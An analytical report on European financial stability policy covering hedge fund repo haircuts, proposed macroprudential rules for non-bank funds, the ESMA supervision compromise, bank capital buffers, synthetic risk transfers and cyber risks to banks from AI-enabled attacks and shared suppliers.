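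But little of this happened in October. The Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited, that gilt and gilt repo markets worked well, and that the cost of trading gilts stayed within its normal range. The Bank's *Gilt edged resilience* says the gilt market had also coped with heavy selling by hedge funds after the war in the Middle East began. It also says that markets stayed orderly after the American tariff announcements of April 2025, but "came close" to becoming disorderly.

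The episode supports a moderate version of the ECB's concern. Leveraged funds made a bad month worse for France, but the wider market absorbed the shock. Hedge funds remain highly leveraged in French government debt even after their sales, so a second shock would affect much the same positions.

### Do lenders raise haircuts in a crisis?

Much of the fear about repo dates from 2007 and 2008. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that the average haircut on a set of complex private securities, many of them built from mortgages, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. At that haircut, a fund that had financed such securities entirely with repo needed its own money for nearly half their value.

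For government bonds, the evidence suggests the opposite. Neamtu's *The Surprising Stability of Hedge Fund Repo Haircuts* (2026), which the Fed published on 25 November 2026, nine days after Vujčić's speech, used data from the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, the American clearing house for Treasury repo. *Margin spiral myth* (Knab, 2026) reports that hedge funds' haircuts there stayed flat through the panic of March 2020, the interest rate shock of 2022, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the tariff shock.

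The Federal Reserve (2023) found that hedge funds did most of their American repo directly with dealers, outside the clearing house. Haircuts seem to have been stable there too, at least in 2020. Mathias Kruttli, Phillip Monin, Lubomir Petrasek and Sumudu Watugala (2021) found that dealers left hedge funds' haircuts and the amounts they lent them almost unchanged that March. Euro-area banks kept their credit terms largely the same during the 2025 tariff turmoil, although clients found it slightly harder to meet margin calls, according to Finadium's *ECB survey shows hedge funds favoring duration and basis trades* (2025).

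Taken together, these findings weaken the idea that lenders in government bond repo cause crises by suddenly raising haircuts. They do not make leverage safe. In March 2020, the funds that Kruttli and his co-authors studied lost 7% on average and cut their Treasury positions by close to 20%, even though their lenders had barely changed the terms. Falling prices and margin calls on futures are enough to make a leveraged fund sell. (The Fed also stepped in within days, so nobody knows what lenders would have done in a longer panic.)

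The case for a permanent minimum haircut therefore has to depend on other arguments. Finadium's *NY Fed Liberty Street Economics post on repo haircuts and fire sales* quoted New York Fed economists' argument that if haircuts are high in good times, lenders will need to raise them less in a crisis. This benefit is small if lenders hardly raise them anyway. Two other arguments on the economists' list still apply. A minimum limits how much funds can borrow before a crisis, and it protects lenders, who then have less reason to pull out.

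Higher haircuts make fund failures rarer but could lead dealers to sell the collateral faster after a failure. A dealer that lent €98 against a €100 bond needs to sell it for at least €98 to avoid a loss, so it may wait for a good price. A dealer that lent €95 can sell at €95 without a loss, so it may sell immediately.

A steady haircut can also be too low. If a lender applies a zero haircut in both good and bad years, the haircut is stable but doesn't limit the fund's leverage.

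### When a haircut of zero makes sense

In the first five months of 2025, more than 60% of Treasury repo outside clearing houses had a haircut of zero, according to OFR's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025). But about half of all zero-haircut repo was between companies in the same group, and hedge funds accounted for roughly a quarter.

Even when the borrower is a hedge fund, a zero haircut does not always leave the lender unprotected. Suppose a fund borrows €100 million from a dealer against one government bond and lends the same dealer €100 million against a very similar bond. If the fund fails, the dealer can set one loan against the other, and it loses only if the prices of the two bonds have moved apart. OFR's *Why Is So Much Repo Not Centrally Cleared* (2023) found that more than 70% of hedge funds' zero-haircut repo was offset in this way. Margin that dealers collected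 on the funds' other trades may have covered some of the rest.

A fixed 2% haircut on the first loan would require the fund to put up €2 million against a risk that is mostly absent. Kahn and McCormick's *Proportionate margining for repo transactions* starts from the principle that margin should reflect the risk and cost of a default. By that standard, a zero haircut can be right for a matched pair of trades but is wrong for a single large bet on French bonds.

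The Bank of England reported in November that some dealers gave hedge funds favourable terms without adequate netting or margin on the client's whole portfolio. It also found that several smaller banks applied no haircut to any of their gilt repo with hedge funds. In these cases the zero haircut probably reflects competition for clients, since a small bank that requires a 2% haircut is likely to lose the business to one that requires none.

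Repo dealers' net lending to the most important kinds of non-bank, including hedge funds and pension funds, has doubled since 2023 from £100 billion to £200 billion, Hedgeweek reported. Hedge funds alone had borrowed almost £100 billion in November 2025, then a record. A small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of this borrowing, often at very short maturities, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*. Hedge funds' borrowing has fallen somewhat since July 2026.

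The Bank has promised to calculate any minimum haircut on a client's whole portfolio, according to *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK* (Pielichata, 2026). This answers most of the objection about matched trades, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce. Each dealer would need a model of how far the prices in a portfolio can move apart, and dealers that want the business have a reason to choose one that understates this risk. A simple floor on the haircuts the models produce would limit the problem.

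### Would the rules make bonds harder to trade?

Hedge funds and their trade bodies say they would. Jillien Flores of the Managed Funds Association stressed how much hedge funds contribute to bond-market liquidity, and favoured voluntary clearing over compulsory rules. Repo does help these markets work. The Banque de France (2026) explained that market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, use it to finance their bond holdings cheaply, which narrows the gap between their buying and selling prices. But this argument applies more to dealers than to hedge funds, and a rule could exempt trades between dealers. Dealers already rarely charge one another haircuts on electronic markets, according to the International Capital Market Association's guide *Demystifying Repo Haircuts* (2025).

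A simple example gives a rough estimate of what a minimum haircut would cost. If hedge fund investors expect 10% a year and repo costs 4%, a 2% haircut replaces €2 of repo with investors' money for every €100 of bonds, which costs an extra 12 cents a year. A fund that previously borrowed the full price of the bonds would want a yield about 0.12 percentage points higher. If that increase spread to all €12.2 trillion of euro area government debt securities, governments would eventually pay almost €15 billion more a year.

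The real cost should be much smaller. Funds with leverage of 25 times already put up €4 for every €100, and most holders of government bonds do not borrow to buy them. Still, governments would bear some of the cost every year, while the benefit would come in rare crises. France would be most affected at the moment, because it needs buyers for its bonds.

The sharper criticism concerns clearing. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), another hedge fund body, told the Bank of England in October that wider clearing could create "new vulnerabilities", according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress*. Funds might replace two-week loans with daily ones, and would then have to find new funding every day in a crisis. City AM's *Bond traders* reported a separate warning that the reforms would "concentrate risks". A clearing house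 does become a single point on which everyone depends. A panel of market participants told the New York Fed that they expected wider clearing to raise costs and perhaps widen the gap between buying and selling prices, according to Finadium's *NY Fed blog*.

The rules should address AIMA's point about daily loans, for example by setting a lower margin for longer loans. But the gilt market already has the weakness AIMA describes, since much of hedge funds' borrowing there is very short-term. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the funds might have to sell gilts quickly if that funding became unavailable.

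Bank of England official Matt Roberts-Sklar disputed that the Bank's plans would reduce liquidity in a crisis, saying they should keep financing available, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026). The Bank also estimates that more clearing would free up to £19 billion of dealers' capacity to trade in normal times and £24 billion under stress, because dealers can offset more of their trades against each other in a clearing house. This estimate does not support minimum haircuts, because they do not free dealers' capacity.

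Regulators can argue that, in opposing minimum haircuts, the industry counts liquidity that may disappear when markets are under stress. A hedge fund with 25 times leverage helps governments by buying at auctions in calm markets, but they cannot rely on it because it may be forced to sell in a crisis. A modest minimum haircut seems justified if it slightly reduces trading in good years but leads to fewer forced sales in bad ones. A 5% haircut on every trade would be much harder to defend, since it would shut down many matched trades that pose little risk.

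### British, American and international plans

The United States has gone furthest. It will require central clearing of most Treasury repo from June 2027, rather than set minimum haircuts. The clearing house will set the margin, which serves much the same purpose as a haircut, as the FSB (2026) noted.

The Bank of England is considering minimum haircuts on uncleared gilt repo and wider clearing. It will publish its preferred package in the first half of 2027 and does not intend to copy the American clearing rule in full. AIMA wants it to wait for evidence from the United States. The Bank will probably publish the package before that evidence exists, but the reforms will take years, so it can still adjust them.

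The Financial Stability Board has a broader role but cannot make binding rules. In 2015 it agreed on minimum haircuts for some uncleared loans to non-banks but exempted loans against government bonds, which are the loans at issue now. It had dropped that reluctance by July 2025, when its recommendations listed minimum haircuts, margins and leverage limits among the tools that authorities should consider. Vujčić's list is similar. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, has gone further and called for an end to zero haircuts, according to a reporter in the Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript* (2025).

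The Board is still working on the data. A task force under Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants common measures of hedge fund leverage, especially in the basis trade. It had planned to publish findings by mid-2026 but ran into inconsistent definitions and legal limits on sharing data across borders, according to Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*. In November it was preparing a consultation that will probably run into 2027. A fund often borrows from several banks, and each bank sees only its own loans. The Central Bank of Ireland has said it cannot reliably identify Irish hedge funds' basis trades.

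Better data would improve any of these rules. A minimum haircut needs less data than a leverage limit, because a bank can apply a haircut without knowing anything about the fund's other lenders.

### What EU law already allows

For more than a decade, the EU's directive on managers of alternative funds has required them to report their funds' leverage and has allowed national authorities to cap it if it threatens the stability of the financial system. ESMA can advise an authority to act but cannot impose a cap itself.

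Authorities have used this power, but on funds other than hedge funds. In 2022 Ireland limited the debt of its property funds to 60% of their assets. In 2024 Ireland and Luxembourg required certain funds that help British pension schemes match their assets to their long-term promises to hold enough capital to survive a three-percentage-point rise in gilt yields. During the gilt crisis of 2022, forced sales by these funds had led the Bank of England to buy gilts.

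The second measure would suit hedge funds better than a simple multiple, because it is based on how large a shock a fund can survive. For a bet on French against German bonds, the test could assume that the spread widens by one percentage point, about as much as it did between February and October. A ten-year position would then lose about 8%, so a fund would need at least €8 of its own money for every €100 of bonds. An authority could apply this to EU-licensed managers without waiting for a new directive.

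But this power would reach few of the funds that matter, because it covers only managers that EU authorities supervise. A fund run from New York or London with no European investors can trade French bonds without coming under it. EU law also sets no general minimum haircut. A 2015 regulation requires firms to report their repo trades but lets them set the haircut, so a minimum would need new legislation.

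The ECB could act more quickly through banks. As supervisor of the largest euro area lenders, it can press them to justify the haircuts they apply to hedge funds, much as the Bank of England has now examined its own dealers. That would not bind American and British dealers lending from London, and euro area banks would complain of losing clients to them. An EU minimum would not bind those dealers either, so the ECB has good reason to seek agreement on haircuts with the Bank of England, which expects to settle on its own plans within months.

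## A system-wide framework for non-banks

Limits on withdrawals, leverage and haircuts each deal with one kind of fund or trade. The ECB's broadest request was for policymakers to judge all the rules for non-banks together, by their effect on markets. In the Review, the ECB said the purpose of its "macroprudential lens" was "to protect market liquidity in times of stress". A fund that plans to sell bonds in a crisis depends on that liquidity because it needs willing buyers.

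### How careful funds can sink a market together

Suppose 20 funds each own €1 billion of the same kind of corporate bond. Each manager expects investors to withdraw at most 5% of the fund, or €50 million, in a bad week, and plans to sell bonds to raise the money. Dealers can normally buy €200 million of these bonds a week without lowering their prices, so a supervisor who checked the funds one at a time would approve all 20 plans.

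If bad news hits every fund in the same week, they have to sell €1 billion of bonds. If the price falls by 1% for every €200 million beyond what dealers can normally take, the bonds lose 4% and each fund loses about €40 million, although no manager borrowed money or took an unusual risk.

If each fund had replaced €20 million of its bonds with cash, together they would sell only €600 million, the price would fall by 2%, and each fund would lose about €20 million. If only one fund had done this, it would hardly affect the price and would still lose about €38 million.

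If cash earns two percentage points less than bonds, the extra cash costs each fund €400,000 a year, or €4 million over ten years. If one crisis comes in that time, the cash saves a fund less than €2 million when it acts alone, but about €20 million when all 20 funds act. Competing managers therefore have little reason to hold the extra cash unless a rule makes the others do the same.

The argument is weaker when prices recover quickly, because investors who can wait may lose nothing. But anyone who has to sell that week, including insurers and companies with no connection to the 20 funds, takes the full loss.

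The ECB also worried about funds that rely on the same source of cash. EconoTimes reported that the Review cited the turmoil of March 2020 and the British gilt crisis of September 2022 as examples of this, and of the danger when many investors hold similar positions. If a hundred funds keep their spare cash in the same few money market funds, each counts the money as available, but the money market funds cannot repay them all at once without selling assets of their own.

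### What the framework could contain

Vujčić returned to the subject on 2 December 2026 in a speech at a Frankfurt conference, *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (ECB, 2026). He called for a more complete macroprudential framework for non-banks, according to *Bce*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The table lists four elements the framework could include and where the ECB has asked for them.

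| Element | What it would add | Where the ECB has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers over a whole group of funds | An authority could tighten withdrawal terms or leverage for all funds of one type | Reviews of November 2025 and May 2026 |
| Recognition across borders | Other countries would apply one country's measure to their own funds | The speech of 2 December 2026 called for cross-border coordination, which is less specific |
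| System-wide stress tests | Banks and non-banks would face the same imaginary shock together | Reviews of November 2025 and May 2026 |
| Shared data | Authorities in different countries could see who holds what | Both of those Reviews and the speech of 2 December |

An authority needs to use powers over a group of funds early. If it lengthened notice periods for some bond funds in the middle of a sell-off, investors in other bond funds would wonder whether theirs was next and withdraw their money while they could. Vujčić said in December that authorities should use ordinary times to build up enough room to act, and should adjust their measures only on clear evidence of a lasting change in the risks. For funds, that favours steady minimum terms over rules that change every few months.

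Recognition across borders matters because funds can be based almost anywhere in the EU. Ireland's limit on the debt of property funds, for example, applies only to Irish funds. If one of them sells a Dublin office block to a fund based in another EU country, and the buyer borrows 80% of the price, debt in the Irish property market rises without either fund breaking the rule. With recognition, the other country would apply the Irish limit to its own fund's Irish property.

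Bank rules already work this way in part, since EU law requires countries to recognise one another's countercyclical capital buffers up to 2.5%. Ireland and Luxembourg did something similar by agreement in 2024, when they adopted matching rules for the funds that serve British pension schemes. If only one of them had acted, managers could have moved their funds to the other.

The EU mostly runs its stress tests one sector at a time. In a December 2025 speech, Christine Lagarde, who also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), cited separate tests of banks, insurers and clearing houses. In tests like these, a bank and an insurer could both pass by each assuming it could sell the same bonds to someone else.

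A system-wide test has at least two rounds. In the first, supervisors describe a shock and each firm reports what it would sell, borrow or withdraw. The supervisors add up the answers and work out how prices would change. In the second, they give the firms these new prices and ask again. In the 20-fund example, the first round would reveal the €1 billion of sales, and the second would show which funds or lenders got into trouble when the price fell by 4%.

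The Bank of England ran such an exercise in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It found that some funds were counting on extra repo loans that banks did not intend to give them, which no test of the funds alone could have revealed. EU authorities also tested banks, insurers, pension funds and investment funds together in 2024, but only against climate-related shocks.

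Good data would help with everything else on the list, because authorities must guess which funds to restrict if they can't see which ones own the same bonds. In his November 2025 speech, de Guindos considered the lack of data especially serious in private markets, where investors buy stakes in companies or lend to them outside public exchanges. These markets had grown to more than €700 billion in the euro area. That is small compared with the banks' roughly €30 trillion, but he warned that debt, secrecy and close links to other firms can turn a local problem into a general crisis.

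### Why Europe wants more non-banks

Banks are poorly suited to financing new companies. Suppose a bank lends €1 million to each of ten start-ups at 8% for a year, and five fail and repay nothing. The bank gets back €5.4 million on its €10 million, however well the other five do. If an investor instead buys €1 million of shares in each, and five fail, four keep their value and one becomes worth 12 times as much, the shares are worth €16 million.

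This kind of money comes mainly from venture capital funds, and from the pension funds, insurers and wealthy people who invest in them. The Commission estimates that European households keep about €10 trillion in bank deposits, and EU policymakers would like some of that money to reach companies through investments. The savings and investments union, which the Commission launched in March 2025, aims to achieve this partly by encouraging people to invest more and making it easier for funds and companies to operate across borders.

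If households moved a tenth of their deposits into funds, the funds would grow by €1 trillion. If all of that money went into bond funds that kept 4% in cash, and investors then withdrew 10% of it, the funds would have €40 billion in cash to meet €100 billion of withdrawals and would have to sell €60 billion of bonds. As funds grow, withdrawals of the same percentage force them to sell more bonds, while the dealers who buy those bonds may not grow as fast.

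But the ECB is less worried about the non-banks that new companies need most, such as venture capital funds. A typical venture capital fund ties up its investors' money for around ten years and borrows little, so it is not vulnerable to a run. Europe could therefore impose strict rules on open-ended bond funds and highly leveraged hedge funds without greatly reducing funding for start-ups. The two aims conflict more in the market for ordinary corporate bonds, where stricter rules for funds could raise borrowing costs for established companies.

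### The fight over central supervision

The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) calls the market integration and supervision package the centrepiece of the savings and investments union. The Commission proposed the package in December 2025, partly to move the supervision of important financial firms from national authorities to ESMA.

Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported that many member states could not accept the original text. Luxembourg, which has Europe's largest fund industry, feared that its supervisor, the CSSF, would have to hand over far-reaching powers. Simon Harris, the Irish finance minister, who began chairing the ministers' meetings in July, said a deal would need everyone "to give a bit", according to The Irish Times' *Harris wants deal on contentious EU capital market reforms by October* (2026).

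The ministers agreed on a compromise on 9 October, with only Belgium planning to abstain. ESMA would supervise the most significant cross-border trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories (firms that hold and transfer shares and bonds), according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). It would also supervise the largest cross-border crypto firms. A new six-member executive board would make decisions about the firms ESMA supervises directly, while national authorities would keep control of ESMA's regulatory decisions, strategy and budget through a separate board.

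The compromise centralises the supervision of some large trading and clearing firms but leaves most funds with national authorities. Euronews' *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA* (2026) presented it as a transfer of power, while Tageblatt's *„Wir wurden gehört“* (2026) reported that Luxembourg's fund industry was relieved that centralisation was no longer being considered.

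An industry group led by the stock exchange operator Euronext criticised the compromise and wanted to go further, asking for a move to ESMA supervision within a year, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*. Euronext runs exchanges in several countries, so a single supervisor would probably be easier for it to deal with.

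The European Parliament's economic committee also took a more ambitious line on 7 December, voting 38 to 8 to put all EU clearing houses and securities depositories under ESMA, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). In a separate vote with the same result, it backed an ESMA-led college of supervisors for large asset management groups. A college is a standing group in which the authorities that supervise different parts of a company share information and coordinate.

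Parliament was due to announce its negotiating mandates at its December session. It must then agree on a final text with the Council. Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma* noted that the committee's position goes beyond the compromise that Luxembourg's finance minister had defended, so these talks may be difficult.

Even Parliament's version would meet only part of the ECB's request. The package would provide some of the more integrated supervision the ECB has asked for, but a central supervisor can only enforce existing rules. If the law lets a bond fund with little cash offer daily withdrawals, ESMA would have to allow this, just as a national authority does now. The college would help more with shared data, because it would combine what several countries know about one asset manager. It would not cover 20 unrelated funds selling the same bonds.

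### How the ECB's request changed in a year

The ECB had already asked for "new macroprudential tools" against liquidity mismatch and leverage in its November 2025 Review. Six months later, it asked for "enhanced macroprudential powers" against the same two problems. Both times, it also called for better data, system-wide stress tests and closer coordination between supervisors, and urged countries to carry out the reforms they had agreed on internationally.

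Both wanted to combine limits on particular firms, such as a cap on a hedge fund's debt, with rules for particular activities, such as a minimum haircut on repo. Firms can avoid either kind of rule more easily when it is used alone.

The powers the ECB wanted in November 2026 were therefore mostly old. One change was the emphasis on market liquidity, which would require policymakers to check whether a market can still function when everyone follows a rule at once, as well as whether each fund would survive.

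The ECB also linked rules for non-banks more closely to growth. In 2025 it wanted the savings and investments union to advance "in parallel" with better rules for non-banks. In November 2026 Vujčić said the two had to go together, Morningstar reported. He also named possible tools for three kinds of fund, whereas de Guindos had given the subject a sentence or two at the same event a year earlier.

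Vujčić's speech on 2 December was a little more modest in tone. His first priority was to change the law on banks' capital buffers, and the non-bank framework came second. He said the task now was to implement the internationally agreed reforms without delay. This may be a realistic judgement of what the EU can do soon, since it has not finished applying the standards it agreed to years ago.

The European Systemic Risk Board has also made "further embedding a system-wide approach to macroprudential policy" one of its priorities, according to Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. In a December 2025 speech, its chair, Christine Lagarde, called for a system-wide perspective, fewer gaps in regulation and reliable data, as Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025) reported.

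### What the Commission has done since 2024

The Commission opened a consultation in May 2024 on whether the EU's macroprudential policies for non-banks were adequate. It asked about liquidity mismatch, leverage, stress tests and coordination between authorities, and accepted responses until November 2024. The European Systemic Risk Board titled its reply *A system-wide approach to macroprudential policy*.

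Since then, the Commission has put more effort into expanding capital markets than into new safeguards for them. Apart from the supervision package, it proposed easier rules for securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the rules in October 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commission welcomes the political agreement reached* (2026). The rules are meant to support securitisation while protecting financial stability. If they work, more of the risk on European loans will move from banks to insurers and funds.

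The Commission decided in May that guidance was enough for money market funds. None of these steps gives authorities the general powers over funds that the ECB wants. The Commission has reasons for caution, including that new liquidity rules for funds began to apply only in April 2026. But its choice of order carries a risk, because the non-bank sector could grow a lot before anyone agrees how to protect markets from it.

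### Do bank-style rules suit funds?

Many fund managers think central banks treat funds too much like banks. A bank needs capital to protect its depositors, but a fund's investors accept the risk of losses when they invest. Requiring a fund to hold bank-style capital would make little sense, because someone would have to provide that capital at the investors' expense.

This is a good argument against capital requirements for ordinary funds, though the ECB has mainly asked for rules on liquidity and leverage. A fund's investors agree to bear its losses, but a fire sale also lowers the value of bonds held by other funds, whose investors made no such agreement. Taxpayers and central banks may also end up helping, as in March 2020.

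Vujčić partly agreed with the managers in December, when he said the approach should be proportionate and adapted to different business models. On that principle, a framework should leave alone most venture capital funds, and also funds that hold only easily traded shares in large companies, unless those funds borrow heavily.

A less common objection is that uniform rules can make funds behave alike. If every fund had to keep its buffer in short-term German government bonds, they would all sell those bonds in the same crisis. Authorities can reduce this danger by letting funds choose among cash, deposits and several kinds of bond. System-wide stress tests would also help show whether a rule was pushing funds towards the same assets.

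### Simpler rules and national supervisors

New powers for authorities are also in tension with the EU's promise to simplify its laws. EFAMA, the European fund industry's trade body, complained in its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* that another recent law, on the protection of small investors, adds complexity instead of removing it. It would probably say the same of a macroprudential law. Newsquawk reported that the ECB's Governing Council supports "an ambitious reform agenda to simplify the prudential framework", so critics can fairly ask why funds should get more rules while banks get simpler ones.

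The two aims are compatible on data reporting. A fund manager may now have to report the same trade under several EU laws, in different formats and to different authorities. If managers reported each trade once and authorities shared the data, managers would save money and supervisors would know more. A power to restrict a group of funds is harder to describe as simplification. The best defence is that the power costs most funds nothing until an authority uses it, and that one EU rule is easier to follow than 27 national ones.

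National resistance may be the biggest obstacle. Luxembourg's finance minister called the supervision package "politically sensitive" for his country, where finance provides a large share of jobs and tax revenue. Small countries also have a practical argument, since their supervisors know the local firms well and can answer them quickly. A distant authority might be slower and would have to build expertise that national supervisors already have.

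National authorities, rather than ESMA, could hold macroprudential powers under a common EU law and recognise one another's measures. But if Luxembourg restricts a fund that sells to German savers and owns French bonds, Luxembourg's industry bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to France and Germany. A national supervisor in that position may well act too late.

ESMA could correct for this if it had the right to request a measure and the national authority had to comply or publicly explain its refusal. Luxembourg would keep its supervisor, and France and Germany would have a way to press for action. The Council and Parliament could add this right to the package they are about to negotiate, but doing so would reopen a compromise that took ministers most of a year to reach.

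## Banks: capital, ties to non-banks and cyber risk

Banks are already subject to the kind of system-wide rules that the ECB wants for funds. In the foreword to the Review, Vujčić partly credited the reforms after the global financial crisis for how well banks have withstood recent shocks. The ECB judged banks strong but still wanted their buffers maintained. It warned that trouble among non-banks could spread to banks and that high energy costs could leave more borrowers unable to repay.

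### How strong the banks are

A bank's main capital ratio is its owners' money divided by its risk-weighted assets, which count a safe loan for less than a risky one. In the ECB's supervisory statistics for mid-2025, the largest euro area banks had an average ratio of about 16%, compared with requirements and guidance of around 11%. Their liquid assets were nearly 1.6 times what they would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, above the legal minimum of 1.

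Banks' return on equity, a year's profit as a share of the owners' money, averaged close to 10% in 2025, according to the ECB, with large differences between countries. As of 9 November 2026, supervisors still described capital and liquidity as robust in the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for the euro area's finance ministers, although more companies were going bankrupt and banks' own borrowing was becoming more expensive. The European Banking Authority's summary *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026) also describes banks across the EU as resilient, but sensitive to a fall in the value of government bonds.

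### Why keep buffers in good times?

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €12 billion of capital. It must hold capital equal to at least 11% of those assets, including a buffer of one percentage point that the national authority can release. A recession then costs it €2 billion. With €10 billion left, it can support only about €91 billion of assets at 11%, so it has to raise new capital or cut its lending by almost a tenth. If the authority releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 10% and the bank can keep all its loans.

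A bank could legally use a capital buffer that regulators have not released. But it would then face limits on dividends and bonuses, and investors would notice, so it may well cut lending before using the buffer. Managers of money market funds are similarly reluctant to use the funds' liquid assets.

Authorities can release only the capital buffers they have already required banks to hold. Before the pandemic, most euro area countries had set their countercyclical buffer, which is designed for release, at zero, so they had little to release in 2020. In May 2026 the ECB therefore wanted authorities to keep their releasable buffers. It thought countries with low buffers might raise them, as long as this did not restrict lending in a weak economy.

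Buffers are also cheapest to hold in good years, because banks can fill them from profits. Lower capital requirements today might increase lending, but banks already pay out about half of their profits in dividends and share buybacks, and they would probably pay out some of the freed capital too.

The ECB told finance ministers that high public debt leaves governments less able to cushion the next shock, so the financial sector needs enough capital to absorb losses itself.

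The ECB examines each large bank every year and then sets it a capital requirement on top of the national buffers. European Newsroom's *ECB finds big eurozone banks robust but warns of geopolitical risks* described the previous round. On 19 November, the day after the Review, the ECB (2026) announced that requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027.

### How losses outside the banks could reach them

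Euro area banks lend little directly to the AI industry. The ECB put the amount at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of everything banks have committed to companies. The estimate leaves out loans made through special purpose vehicles and loans for data centres that are classed as property in the statistics, both of which are common in AI finance. Even if the true figure were three times as high, the share would be under 4%.

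Banks are also tied to non-banks through their funding. Euro area banks owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, and the ECB found that much of this money is short-term. Suppose a fund keeps €500 million on deposit at a bank. AI shares fall, the fund's investors ask for their money back, and the fund withdraws the deposit to pay them. The bank then has to find €500 million that week, even though none of its loans has gone bad.

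Liquidity rules already assume that banks lose most deposits of this kind in a crisis, so the bank should have enough cash to cover the withdrawals. The damage may come afterwards, if the bank protects its remaining cash by lending less to hedge funds. The funds then have to sell securities, and prices fall. The bank probably holds similar securities as collateral for other loans, and that collateral may no longer fully cover some of them.

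Banks also own government bonds, partly to satisfy those liquidity rules. The French sell-off of October 2026 cut the price of ten-year bonds by about 5%, a loss of €500 million on a holding of €10 billion. A bank that intends to keep its bonds until they mature doesn't have to record that loss, but if depositors withdraw their money and it has to sell the bonds, it must. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after it sold bonds at a loss and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had been exempt from the liquidity requirement that applies to all EU banks, so a similar failure is less likely in the EU.

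### A risk transfer, step by step

In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays an investor to bear some of the losses. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* that non-bank investors now protect euro area banks against some of the losses on about €630 billion of loans, and that the ECB sees banks' growing reliance on these investors as a possible risk to financial stability.

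Suppose Bank A has lent €1 billion to companies and must hold capital of 12% against the loans, or €120 million. A credit fund agrees to bear the first €80 million of losses and hands over that amount upfront. In return, Bank A pays the fund a fee of €8 million a year on top of ordinary interest. The remaining €920 million is now much safer for the bank. If the rules count only 15% of it as risky, Bank A needs about €17 million of capital. The deal frees just over €100 million of capital, enough to support about €860 million of new loans.

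If the fund used only its investors' money, the first €80 million of losses falls outside the banking system. But a fund can raise its return by borrowing. For example, it might put up €30 million and borrow the other €50 million from Bank B. If the fund doesn't repay, Bank B can claim only the fund's stake in the deal.

| Losses on Bank A's loans | Borne by the fund's investors | Borne by Bank B | Borne by Bank A |
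|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €20 million | – | – |
| €50 million | €30 million | €20 million | – |
| €80 million | €30 million | €50 million | – |
| €100 million | €30 million | €50 million | €20 million |

If Bank A had made the €50 million loan itself, it would bear most of an €80 million loss that it had paid the investor to cover. A supervisor who knew about the loan should refuse to let the bank hold less capital. A loan from Bank B is harder to spot, because Bank A may not know how the investor raised the money. Bank B holds capital against its loan, but probably much less than €50 million. If Bank A also lends to funds that protect Bank B, the two banks are partly insuring each other.

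The arrangement can cause trouble even if the loans stay sound. These deals expire, usually after a few years. If the fund has lost money on AI shares by then and does not want to renew, Bank A must find €100 million of capital again or lend less. If the whole €630 billion market had the same terms as this example, it would free about €65 billion of capital. The deals expire at different times, so banks would not have to replace all of it in one bad year.

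### Cyberattacks and shared suppliers

AI could also harm banks even if share prices don't fall. The Review's foreword mentions rising cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". Capital offers little protection against either, because even a bank with a capital ratio of 16% can't make payments while its payment system is down.

The latest AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks on them very quickly. Katanich (2026), in *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, gave the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic made but at first withheld because hackers could misuse it. In June Anthropic released a public version with safeguards. A bank that installs software fixes once a month can leave a known flaw open for four weeks. This delay was less dangerous when attackers also needed weeks to exploit a flaw.

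Installing fixes faster has its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. Each customer had chosen its supplier reasonably, but sharing one supplier exposed them to the same fault, much as the 20 funds that own the same bonds are exposed to the same losses.

More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools, so their list of outside suppliers is growing. Most leading AI developers are outside the EU. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in July that this leaves the EU strategically dependent on them, Katanich reported. The board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

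### What EU rules and supervisors require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and most other financial firms to manage their technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and oversee their suppliers. The most important firms must also let testers simulate real attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* noted that DORA also specifies terms for contracts with technology suppliers. These include rights to inspect the supplier and, for important services, a workable way to leave.

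A single bank has little bargaining power over a large cloud provider. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), for banking, insurance and markets, therefore oversee the most critical suppliers themselves. In November 2025 they named 19, including cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) says they have asked relevant suppliers how they handle the new AI threats and expect to examine this more closely in 2027.

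Their powers are limited, however. They can fine a supplier that withholds information, but can only recommend that it fix a weakness. As a last resort, a bank's supervisor can tell the bank to stop using the supplier, but that threat isn't very credible if the supplier runs half of the bank's systems.

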